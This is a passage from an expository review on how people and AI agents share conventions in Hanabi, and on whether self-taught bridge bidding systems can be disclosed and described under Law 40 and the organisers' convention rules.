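With Outer, people did hardly better than if they had always picked the card that was safest on a literal reading of the hints. Yet Outer's hints, taken literally, ruled out an average of 39% of the possible identities of the cards in the person's hand, slightly more than the other agents' hints did.

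The trouble seems to come from how people interpreted the hints. They played a card immediately after 56% to 60% of hints, whichever agent had given them. These plays failed 8% of the time after hints from Full or Intentional, and 31% after hints from Outer. People evidently tended to read a hint as a suggestion to play something. Only Intentional and Full allowed for this tendency, although all three agents follow simple hand-written rules.

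The contrast also holds within individuals. All 22 people who played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

A larger gap did not always bring a better score. Under the official rules, people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional, 7.2 with Full and 2.9 with Outer. Full probably scored lower than Intentional because of the cards it played. Its plays failed 15.4% of the time, losing about 920 lives in 682 games, while Intentional almost never played a card that wasn't certain to be safe. If a person pointed out a card only to stop Full from discarding it, Full might play it instead. An agent can therefore misread people's hints even when people understand the hints it gives.

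### What a gap does not prove

*The Convention Gap* proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. In over two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

A gap well away from zero is therefore good evidence that the partner's choices conveyed something extra, as long as nobody peeked or chatted. It doesn't prove that the players had a convention, because a partner who prefers to point out playable cards also creates a gap, even with no agreement between the players. In one simulation, a player that always played the card just pointed out had a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner.

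A gap of zero also does not show that a partner's choices conveyed nothing. An agent that plays only cards that are certain to succeed always has a gap of zero. When the researchers paired the language model GPT-5.4 with a version of Full, 96% of its plays were certain to succeed, so its gap of only 1.3 points is very weak evidence of how it interpreted hints. Gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 agent, the level-1 agent's overall gap was 0.1 because small positive gaps on more common plays offset a gap of −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed out.

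The comparison between human and AI partners has weaknesses. Two of the 228 people in Eger and colleagues' experiment made 53% of the human plays. Leaving them out barely changes the gap, which becomes 16.8 points. A larger problem is that the human pairs came from a community of enthusiasts, so the difference between 26.2 and 16.4 does not measure the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI. The differences among the three agents are better evidence because they come from one experiment with random assignment.

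### Hints that point to a different card

In their October 2026 follow-up, Fukushima and Puphal compared human pairs with off-belief agents, whose higher levels infer more from a partner's choices. The level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points with a copy of itself, while the human pairs averaged 18.52. Much of that difference comes from games in which the human pairs lost all three lives and scored zero. These were a fifth of their games, and the others averaged 23.3, according to *The Convention Gap*.

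The agents and people share their most common convention, which is to play a card as soon as a colour hint points it out. The hint does not reveal the rank, so the chance of failure at level 5 would be 41% based on the literal information alone, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. The agents and people differ most when a player responds to a hint by playing a card that the hint did not touch.

| Play | Share of human plays | Human gap | Share of level-5 plays | Level-5 gap |
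|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after a colour hint on that card | 29.0% | +40.9 | 40.4% | +40.3 |
| Straight after a colour hint on a different card | 2.6% | +61.3 | 0.3% | +13.7 |
| Straight after a rank hint on a different card | 1.3% | +41.1 | 0.2% | +10.3 |

The finesse is one such play. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same website showed the same pattern, with gaps of 48.9 points after colour hints on a different card and 39.9 after rank hints.

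Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce the finesse, in which a hint about one card gets another card played. Each level interprets hints as if the level below had given them. If no lower level uses hints this way, a higher level has no basis for interpreting them this way, so adding more levels would not help.

The hanab.live community publishes and teaches the finesse as part of its conventions, so even new partners may already share it. Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs of near-strangers, who had played one game together and no more than two each in the collection. These pairs had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. The error margins overlap, so playing together repeatedly may add little to what a published system already provides. In the first five turns, people had a gap of 18.3 points, compared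 with 6.8 for level 5, as one would expect of players who already know a system. Results might be quite different for casual players who have never studied these conventions.

No people played with the off-belief agents in this study, but games between agents of different levels show what can happen when one player reads too much into a partner's hints. When a level 5 agent played a card immediately after receiving a colour hint about it, the play failed about 1% of the time if the hint came from a copy of itself and 13.3% of the time if it came from a level 1 agent. Level 1 and level 5 averaged 19.33 points together, compared with 21.09 for level 1 paired with its own copy. A person who mistakes an agent's ordinary hint for a finesse could lose lives in the same way.

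### Blocking a convention

The gap shows where players rely on a convention, but not how many points they would lose without it. To measure that loss, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain kinds of play. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to make a play of the chosen kind, the program took the agent's next-best action instead. Because blocking any common play does some harm, they also blocked random plays at the same rate for comparison. Every version of the experiment used the same 1,000 decks.

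One set of tests covered the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking the largest contributor lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, and the remaining difference of 0.12 could be due to chance. The losses from blocking each of the eight separately added up to 0.77 points, whereas blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84.

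When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they often played it on their next turn instead, and the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Preventing only one of the two players from playing immediately lowered the score by 0.92 points. When neither player could ever play a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points, because waiting a turn no longer helped.

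This suggests that an agent and a person could manage without one shared convention if they had other ways to get the same card played. If they lacked several related conventions, the combined loss could be much larger than the individual losses suggest. The experiment is a mild version of that problem because a blocked agent takes a sensible alternative action, while a person who misunderstands a hint may play the wrong card and lose a life. However, the agents had no chance to retrain around the blocks, and retraining might have reduced the losses.

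Fukushima and Puphal could not measure the value of the finesse in this way because the agents hardly ever use it. The finesse is the convention on which people and these agents differ most, and its value is therefore the least certain.

### Programs that stand in for people

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies that any researcher can use as test partners (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They started by training networks to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

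Imitation alone produced brittle players. Copies of the two-player networks scored zero in 11% to 18% of their games with each other, and copies of the three-player networks did so in 66% to 76%. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the networks by self-play, training each one to minimise

(1 − λ) × *L* + λ × D(τ ‖ π).

*L* is the usual self-play objective, which is lower when the agent does better. τ is the imitation network, π is the proxy, and D is the same penalty as in the driving study. After this training, fewer than 0.4% of games scored zero.

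To check whether the proxies still played like people, the researchers tested them on human games that the proxies had not trained on. The two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less than for the imitation networks. The proxies were also close to people in how often they gave hints and how much they knew about the cards they played.

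Researchers who enter the challenge receive 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players. They can then play 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet, but cannot download them to train against. The first two-player results were as follows.

| Agent | Human games available for training | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an imitation network, full data | Over 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 |
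| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation network, small data | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

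Off-belief learning did better than every method that had only the small set of human games. An agent trained with an imitation network overtook it only with the full data, by about 1.5 points. Knowing the human conventions seems to help in Hanabi, but learning them from records takes a great many games. In the driving study, 30 minutes of human data were enough, possibly because the drivers needed to learn a few common habits, while Hanabi players use many conventions that each come up rarely.

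Other-Play had a median of 19 but an average of 13.91, which suggests that many of its games went well and a sizeable minority went very badly. The imitation-only agent predicted human moves better than any other ranked agent, yet it scored only 2.12. An agent can predict people well in familiar positions and still fail after one unusual move.

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025, and Dizdarević and colleagues tested it in only 100 games, so its results are a poor guide to what newer models can do. A written description of the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but the model still scored zero in at least half its games. With three players, where the researchers had no off-belief agent to test, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 14.62 points. The three-player proxies averaged 20.86 when they played with each other.

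These rankings are only as reliable as the proxies, and a network trained only by imitation can fail to reproduce the finesse. When Fukushima and Puphal's imitation network, trained on 1,700 of the released games, played a card straight after a colour hint on a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. A network trained in the same way on games by level-5 agents reproduced most of those agents' conventions, and more of them as the number of games increased.

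The challenge's proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and had further training, so they may have kept the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. The checks on hints and card knowledge average over whole games, so they would probably not reveal a missing finesse. If the proxies lack it, tests with them would overstate how compatible off-belief agents are with experienced people. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test of the proxies is direct play with people, which they leave to future work.

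### Learning a machine's convention with practice

Most of these comparisons treat a person's habits as fixed, but someone who keeps playing with the same agent might learn its conventions. The games from Eger and colleagues' experiment are not well suited to testing this. The agent was chosen at random for each game, so a person who had begun to understand Outer might face Full in the next one, and half of the participants played no more than two games.

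*The Convention Gap* tried to estimate whether people improved, using 23 cases in which someone had played at least ten games with the same agent. The statistical model failed the paper's reliability checks, so the paper drew no conclusion. For 20 regular hanab.live players with human partners, the gap rose by about 0.18 points per game. The plausible range runs from almost zero to 0.39, and the estimate leaves out unfinished games, so it is weak evidence of learning even with human partners.

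How long a convention takes to learn depends on how often it comes up. The agents in Eger and colleagues' experiment gave about ten hints per game. If an agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as one Other-Play agent did, an attentive person might notice within a game or two. Rarer conventions would take much longer. On hanab.live, someone played a card straight after a colour hint on a different card about once every two games. At that rate, a newcomer would need about 18 games to see ten examples. Guessing is also risky, because players cannot see their own cards until they play them, and each mistake loses one of the three lives.

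A direct test would keep each person with one agent for at least 20 games and record how often the person's plays fail after the agent's hints. Half the participants could read a description of the agent's conventions first. Hu and Sadigh found that people did better when they knew which instruction an agent had followed, which suggests that this half would have an advantage. But a person had put those agents' conventions into words beforehand. If an agent invented its own conventions, someone would have to work out what they are before describing them.

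## Whether a machine-made convention can be disclosed and understood

A Hanabi team has no opponents, so its conventions only need to make sense to the players who use them. In bridge, the opponents are entitled to know what each bid means, so a pair with an invented system has to explain it to people who never trained with it and will use the explanation to play against the pair.

### The duty to disclose

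PZBS's *Partnership Understandings* gives the English text of Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, which covers agreements between partners. An agreement counts whether the partners discussed it or picked it up from playing together. Partners must make all their agreements available to the opponents. If an opponent asks about a bid, the bidder's partner must disclose everything they know about it from agreement or shared experience, but need not disclose inferences based on general bridge knowledge. If poor disclosure harms the opponents, the tournament director adjusts the score.

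Two copies of a self-taught program may have bid millions of deals together. Almost everything one copy infers from the other's bids comes from that experience, so the exception for general knowledge would rarely apply.

The World Bridge Federation (WBF) left Law 40 unchanged in its January 2024 revision. In June 2022, the WBF had invited suggestions for the next edition, both to change a law's effect and to improve its wording (*The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027*, 2022).

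Law 40 also limits how a person and a program could share a system. Players may look at the opponents' system card on their turn, but not at their own card during the auction. They may not use any other memory aid unless the organisers allow it. A person who partnered a program in a tournament would therefore have to memorise its system.

Both partners must also use the same agreed meaning for a call, so a pair cannot agree that 2♦ shows hearts when the program bids it and diamonds when the person does. ACBL regulations bar a pair from changing its basic system during a session and require the director's permission to change even one convention. An adaptive program would therefore need permission to switch from natural responses to transfers after a few deals.

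### Systems that organisers restrict

Disclosing an agreement does not always make it permissible. Law 40 defines *special partnership understandings* as those whose meaning a significant number of players in the tournament might not readily understand or anticipate. These include every artificial call unless the organisers decide otherwise. The organisers may allow such agreements, ban them or attach conditions.

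ACBL (2025), the American League's current set of convention charts, took effect on June 16, 2025. Two charts for less experienced players list the agreements a pair may use. The Open Chart and the more permissive Open+ Chart instead allow everything they do not prohibit. Several of the invented openings from the earlier comparison would conflict with even the Open Chart.

| Opening | Whose program | Under the Open Chart |
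|---|---|---|
| 1♥: 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts | Tian and colleagues | Illegal for the first two players to speak, because it can be too weak |
| 1NT: 12–17 points, balanced | Tian and colleagues | Illegal, because it covers six different point counts and the limit is five |
| 1♣: 9–19 points, 4–6 hearts | Ho and Lin | Illegal for the first two players with many 9-point hands |
| 1♦: 10+ points, 5+ hearts | Yeh and Lin | Legal only in rounds of six or more deals, with a warning and a written defence |
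| 1NT: 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | Yeh and Lin | Illegal if partner may pass it |

A natural one-level opening in the first two seats needs at least 8 points, or enough length in the two longest suits to compensate. A hand with four points would need all 13 cards in those two suits. The published ranges may include a few freak hands, but the openings would still be prohibited, because the chart bars any that *could* be too weak and does not let players use judgement to stretch the limit.

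A pair that plays an opening like Yeh and Lin's 1♦ must warn its opponents before play and give each of them a copy of a suggested defence. If the League has no official defence to the opening, the pair must submit one for approval. A human pair with one unusual opening can do this, but the designers of a self-taught system would first have to work out what the opening means and how best to bid against it.

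The World Bridge Federation (WBF) classes some bidding systems as *Highly Unusual Methods*. Under the definition in WBF (2000), a system qualifies if, for example, an opening pass may show a good hand or a one-level opening may be a king or more below average strength. An average hand has 10 points and a king counts three, so a system with Tian and colleagues' 1♥ opening would qualify. The WBF has since changed the policy and now uses a version from 2024. Its *Systems regulations* for a championship with youth events ban Highly Unusual Methods altogether and require the young players to register their convention cards in advance so that other teams can study them.

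The South African Bridge Federation (SABF) puts a system in a restricted class if its basic opening structure changes with vulnerability or with the player's position at the table. Many learned bidders take both as inputs, so their systems could end up in that class even if no one intended it.

Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored disclosure rules and system restrictions, as earlier researchers had. They point out that SAYC satisfies both, which is another practical advantage of starting from it. A designer could make an invented system legal by blocking prohibited openings during training. This might lower its score, but the published matches against WBridge5 don't measure by how much.

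### The argument over unusual systems

Players disagree about these limits. *Forcing Pass Systems*, a discussion on the Bridge Base Online forum, concerns systems in which partner may not pass an opening pass. One player gives several reasons to ban them: opponents need a lot of time to prepare, which is unreasonable in a short event; spectators and commentators cannot follow the bidding; and the results may become more random. Another post adds that unusual methods often gain points because opponents do not know them, not because they are better. Learned bidders may have gained points against WBridge5 in the same way.

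Others in that discussion blame the opponents for not preparing. Bridge Bulletin (2018), the American League's magazine, gives a better argument for tolerance. It explains that the Open charts allow most bids partly to encourage experimentation, since every convention in use was once a player's invention.

The objection about preparation time is stronger against a wholly invented system than against one strange opening, because opponents would have to prepare for every later call as well. But if thousands of people play against copies of the same program, they can share what they learn about it, so the effort may be worthwhile. Preparing for one human pair helps only against that pair.

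### What computer championships required

Programs have also had to explain their bids to each other. The World Computer-Bridge Championship ran 23 times, most recently in San Francisco in 2019. The official championships have ended, according to the event's website, so no official conditions are in force, but the older rules show how the organisers handled these explanations.

The World Computer-Bridge Championship's *Allowable Systems and Conventions* barred programs from playing unusual systems that opponents would need extensive programming to handle. It also prohibited artificial one-level openings, a rule that would have excluded both Yeh and Lin's system and Ho and Lin's.

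Developers listed their conventions on a standard spreadsheet that an opposing program could load before the match, so only uncommon bids needed an explanation during play. Programs did not have to explain a transfer after 1NT, for example, which human players have to alert. The organiser of the World Computer-Bridge Championship wrote in an account of the 2005 event that developers needed to know their rivals' methods well in advance to program defences.

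During the match, a program called a table manager passed the bids and cards between the players. According to *More About the Bots*, a guide to bridge programs, this let them play without human help except for questions about bidding, which the programs' authors and the operator handled by message. So the explanations ultimately came from people who had written the bidding rules. Nobody writes the bidding rules of a self-taught network, so its developer would have to work out what a bid means before explaining it.

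Players debated the restrictions in *2014 bridge computer championship*, a forum thread started by patroclo. Much of the debate concerned Moscito, an artificial system in which a 1♦ opening shows at least four hearts and 9 to 14 points. One player understood that the organisers had banned such systems after the program GIB did well with a version of Moscito, partly because rival developers had to write a lot of extra code. Another thought that artificial systems suit a computer's strengths, so designers had no reason to avoid them. A third replied that winning this way was like exploiting a bug, because rival programs were unprepared for such bids.

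Two of the players suggested that programs should not have to describe their bids in words. Instead, a program could give its opponents 100 or 1,000 random hands that fit its bidding so far. It could also answer direct questions about whether a player might hold a particular hand. Both ideas would work for a neural network, because they only require running it.

### Describing a bid by sampling

To describe an opening, a researcher can deal many random hands, let the network bid each one and keep the hands on which it makes that opening. The researcher then looks for ranges of points and suit lengths that fit most of them.

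Suppose a network receives 100,000 random hands as dealer and opens 1♦ on 8,000 of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hands on which the network opens 1♦ | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 points, at least five hearts | 6,800 | 85% |
| 6–9 points, at least six hearts | 720 | 9% |
| 10–15 points, four hearts and at least five clubs | 320 | 4% |
| 18 or more points, at most one heart | 160 | 2% |

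The obvious description, "10 to 15 points and at least five hearts", would fit on a convention card and covers 85% of the openings.

A description can also be wrong because the network doesn't make the bid on every hand that fits. Suppose 7,600 of the 100,000 hands have 10 to 15 points and at least five hearts. The network opens 1♦ on 6,800 of them and chooses another bid on the remaining 800, perhaps because they also contain five spades. A partner who hears 1♠ would be wrong to conclude that the opener cannot have five hearts. A good report on a bid would give both the percentage of 1♦ openings that fit the description (85%) and the percentage of fitting hands that the network opens 1♦ (89%).

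The same method works for later calls, but it takes more deals. The researcher deals all four hands, lets the networks bid, and keeps the deals that produce the auction in question. If that auction comes up once in 10,000 deals, collecting 1,000 examples takes about ten million deals.

### Why the missing hands matter

A human partner who relies on the short description will sometimes make serious bidding mistakes. With four hearts and 10 points, they might jump to 4♥. If the opener has 18 points and one heart, the pair plays in 4♥ with only five trumps and may have missed a slam in another suit.

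A copy of the network would have trained on all four kinds of hand. It may have learned never to jump to 4♥ at once, so that a strong opener has time to show the real hand. Law 40 lets players depart from their announced system only if their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect the departure. The copy has more reason, so the 15% that the description leaves out is an undisclosed agreement.

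An opponent's own cards can make the rare hands much more likely. Suppose an opponent has six hearts. The opener is then about a sixth as likely as usual to have five or more hearts, and about two and a half times as likely to have one or none. If we adjust every row of the table in this way and ignore high cards, the share of strong hands rises from 2% to about 23%. An opponent who trusts the description will assume that the opener has at most 15 points, and may enter the auction and take a large penalty.

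Showing the opponents sample hands would help, but a small sample can miss the 2% that are strong. The chance that 100 random examples include none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 examples, the chance is practically zero, but nobody can read 1,000 hands during an auction.

Sampling only hands that are possible given the opponent's own cards would be better. The opponent with six hearts would then see a strong hand in almost a quarter of the examples. The opponent could not send their cards to the program that made the bid, since this would reveal their hand, but a neutral server could run the network for them.

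### Rules learned from a bridge simulation

The invented example has four simple groups, but a real bid may have many irregular exceptions. In *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge* (2020), Ventos, Braun and colleagues at the French company NukkAI tested how well short rules could describe one real bidding decision.

In their problem, West opens 4♠, which shows a weak hand with long spades. North doubles, showing a good hand that is usually short in spades, and East passes. South has to choose between passing, which leaves West to play in 4♠ doubled, and bidding. Bridge experts had not agreed on a precise rule for this choice.

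The researchers asked experts to define the hands on which West opens 4♠ and North doubles. They then generated 1,000 hands for South. For each one, they dealt the other three hands in 1,000 ways that fitted the auction, and used double-dummy results to decide whether South should pass or bid. Removing the close decisions left 961 hands, of which South should pass on 623 and bid on 338.

Two rule-learning programs then looked for patterns in those decisions. The researchers measured *fidelity*, the share of South hands for which a set of rules gives the same answer as the simulation. Passing every time would have matched the simulation on 65% of the hands.

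| Description | Size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Short set of learned rules | 6 rules | 83.5% |
| Longer set of learned rules | 20 rules | 88.2% |
| Most accurate decision tree | 22 nodes | 89.8% |
| Rules edited by bridge experts | 5 rules | 90.6% |

The first three figures are averages on hands the programs had not learned from. The experts' figure covers all 961 hands, including ones used to learn the tree the experts started from. On the same full set, one of the longer sets of learned rules scored 89.7%, so the experts mainly made the rules shorter without making them less accurate.

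According to the experts' rules, South should bid with no spades, with at least six cards in another suit, or with at least 16 points. The other three rules cover particular hand shapes with one or two spades. The experts produced the rules by removing tests that few examples supported, such as one for having exactly four points, and merging overlapping ranges.

Such editing makes sense when the odd cases are accidents of a small sample. It would be riskier for a self-taught bidder, because an odd-looking exception may be part of the system, and the bidder's partner may have learned to allow for it.

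Even after extensive expert work on a single decision, the best rules disagree with the simulation on about one hand in ten. Ventos and colleagues also described a calculation of the best call, not how a network bids. The same tools could learn rules for when a network makes a particular bid, but describing a whole system would require such rules for thousands of auctions.

NukkAI is better known for NooK, a program that beat human champions in 2022. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that NooK and eight world champions played the same 800 deals against older programs, and that NooK scored higher in 67 of the 80 sets of ten deals. The organisers had fixed every contract in advance, so the match tested card play without bidding and provides no evidence that a program can explain a bidding system. NukkAI had not revealed how NooK worked. The article's guess is that it combined neural networks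 with logical rules, which might make its choices easier to explain than those of a neural network alone.

### Judgement and published notes

Defenders of invented systems can reply that human systems are not fully described either. A project proposal from the University of Western Australia (UWA) points out that system cards leave much to the partners' implicit understanding. It suggests showing partners random deals to uncover disagreements they had not noticed, which is much like sampling a network's bids. In the 2014 discussion, one player thought a strict logical definition of a SAYC opening would be harder to write than one for Moscito.

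Law 40 allows for some of this. Partners have to use the same methods, but their style and judgement may differ. But repeated departures from the announced system become an implicit agreement, which the pair has to disclose. A person may depart from the system once, on a whim, whereas a fixed network that opens 1♦ on a certain strong hand will do so every time, or with the same probability each time. Its departures can therefore hardly count as one-off judgements.

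Commercial bridge robots also have gaps between their notes and their bids. Bridge Base Online (BBO) publishes a summary of the system that its robots play in some games. A player can click on a robot's bid for an explanation, or hover over a possible bid to see how the robot would interpret it. BBO's *About the Free UK InterCity Robot Individual* (2025) recommends checking these explanations to prevent misunderstandings. They give a player much more help than Law 40 normally allows at a tournament.

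The notes leave some choices open. After a 1♥ opening, a responder with four hearts can raise to 2♥ with 5 to 10 points or jump to 3♥ with 9 to 11. A hand with 9 or 10 points fits both descriptions, and the summary does not explain how the robot chooses between them. BBO also asks readers to report errors in the notes.

A program may even override its own rules. *More About the Bots* identifies BBO's robot as GIB, Matthew Ginsberg's program. Lockhart and colleagues explain that GIB used the search during play to replace the call its rules suggested if another call scored better. An explanation based on the rules would then be wrong about the hand GIB held. This is good evidence that such mismatches can occur, but it does not show how often they occur on BBO today, because the search dates from the 1990s and the current robots may use it differently or not at all.

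GIB also shows that a site may choose a familiar system over a stronger one. In *Who Decided 2/1 as GIB system?* (2014), one player recalled that GIB used a version of Moscito in competition. GIB plays 2/1, a common American system, on BBO, and another player thought a major reason was that people could understand it. Funbridge, another online bridge service, offers 2/1 and two versions of SAYC, and lets players change individual conventions.

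### Familiar, describable and true

Familiar conventions are not always easy to describe, and programs do not always follow their published notes. Most online players know how SAYC opens the bidding, but few could define exactly which hands qualify. By contrast, Moscito's 1♦ opening is strange to most players but takes one line to describe. GIB's notes can describe a familiar system clearly and still be wrong about the bid the program has just made.

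A familiar convention helps a partner who has no time to learn a new one. For a partner who is willing to study, a short description is enough, provided the exceptions are rare or harmless. Opponents need the description to be accurate, because they have not trained with the program and cannot correct for what the description leaves out.

The truth of a description is the easiest of the three to test. A tournament organiser could keep a fixed copy of the program, deal it new hands, and count how often its bids differ from the description. If 300 new examples of a bid contain no exception, the organiser can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of such bids. The organiser would have to repeat the test whenever the developer retrained the network, since a small change in its bidding could make the description false.
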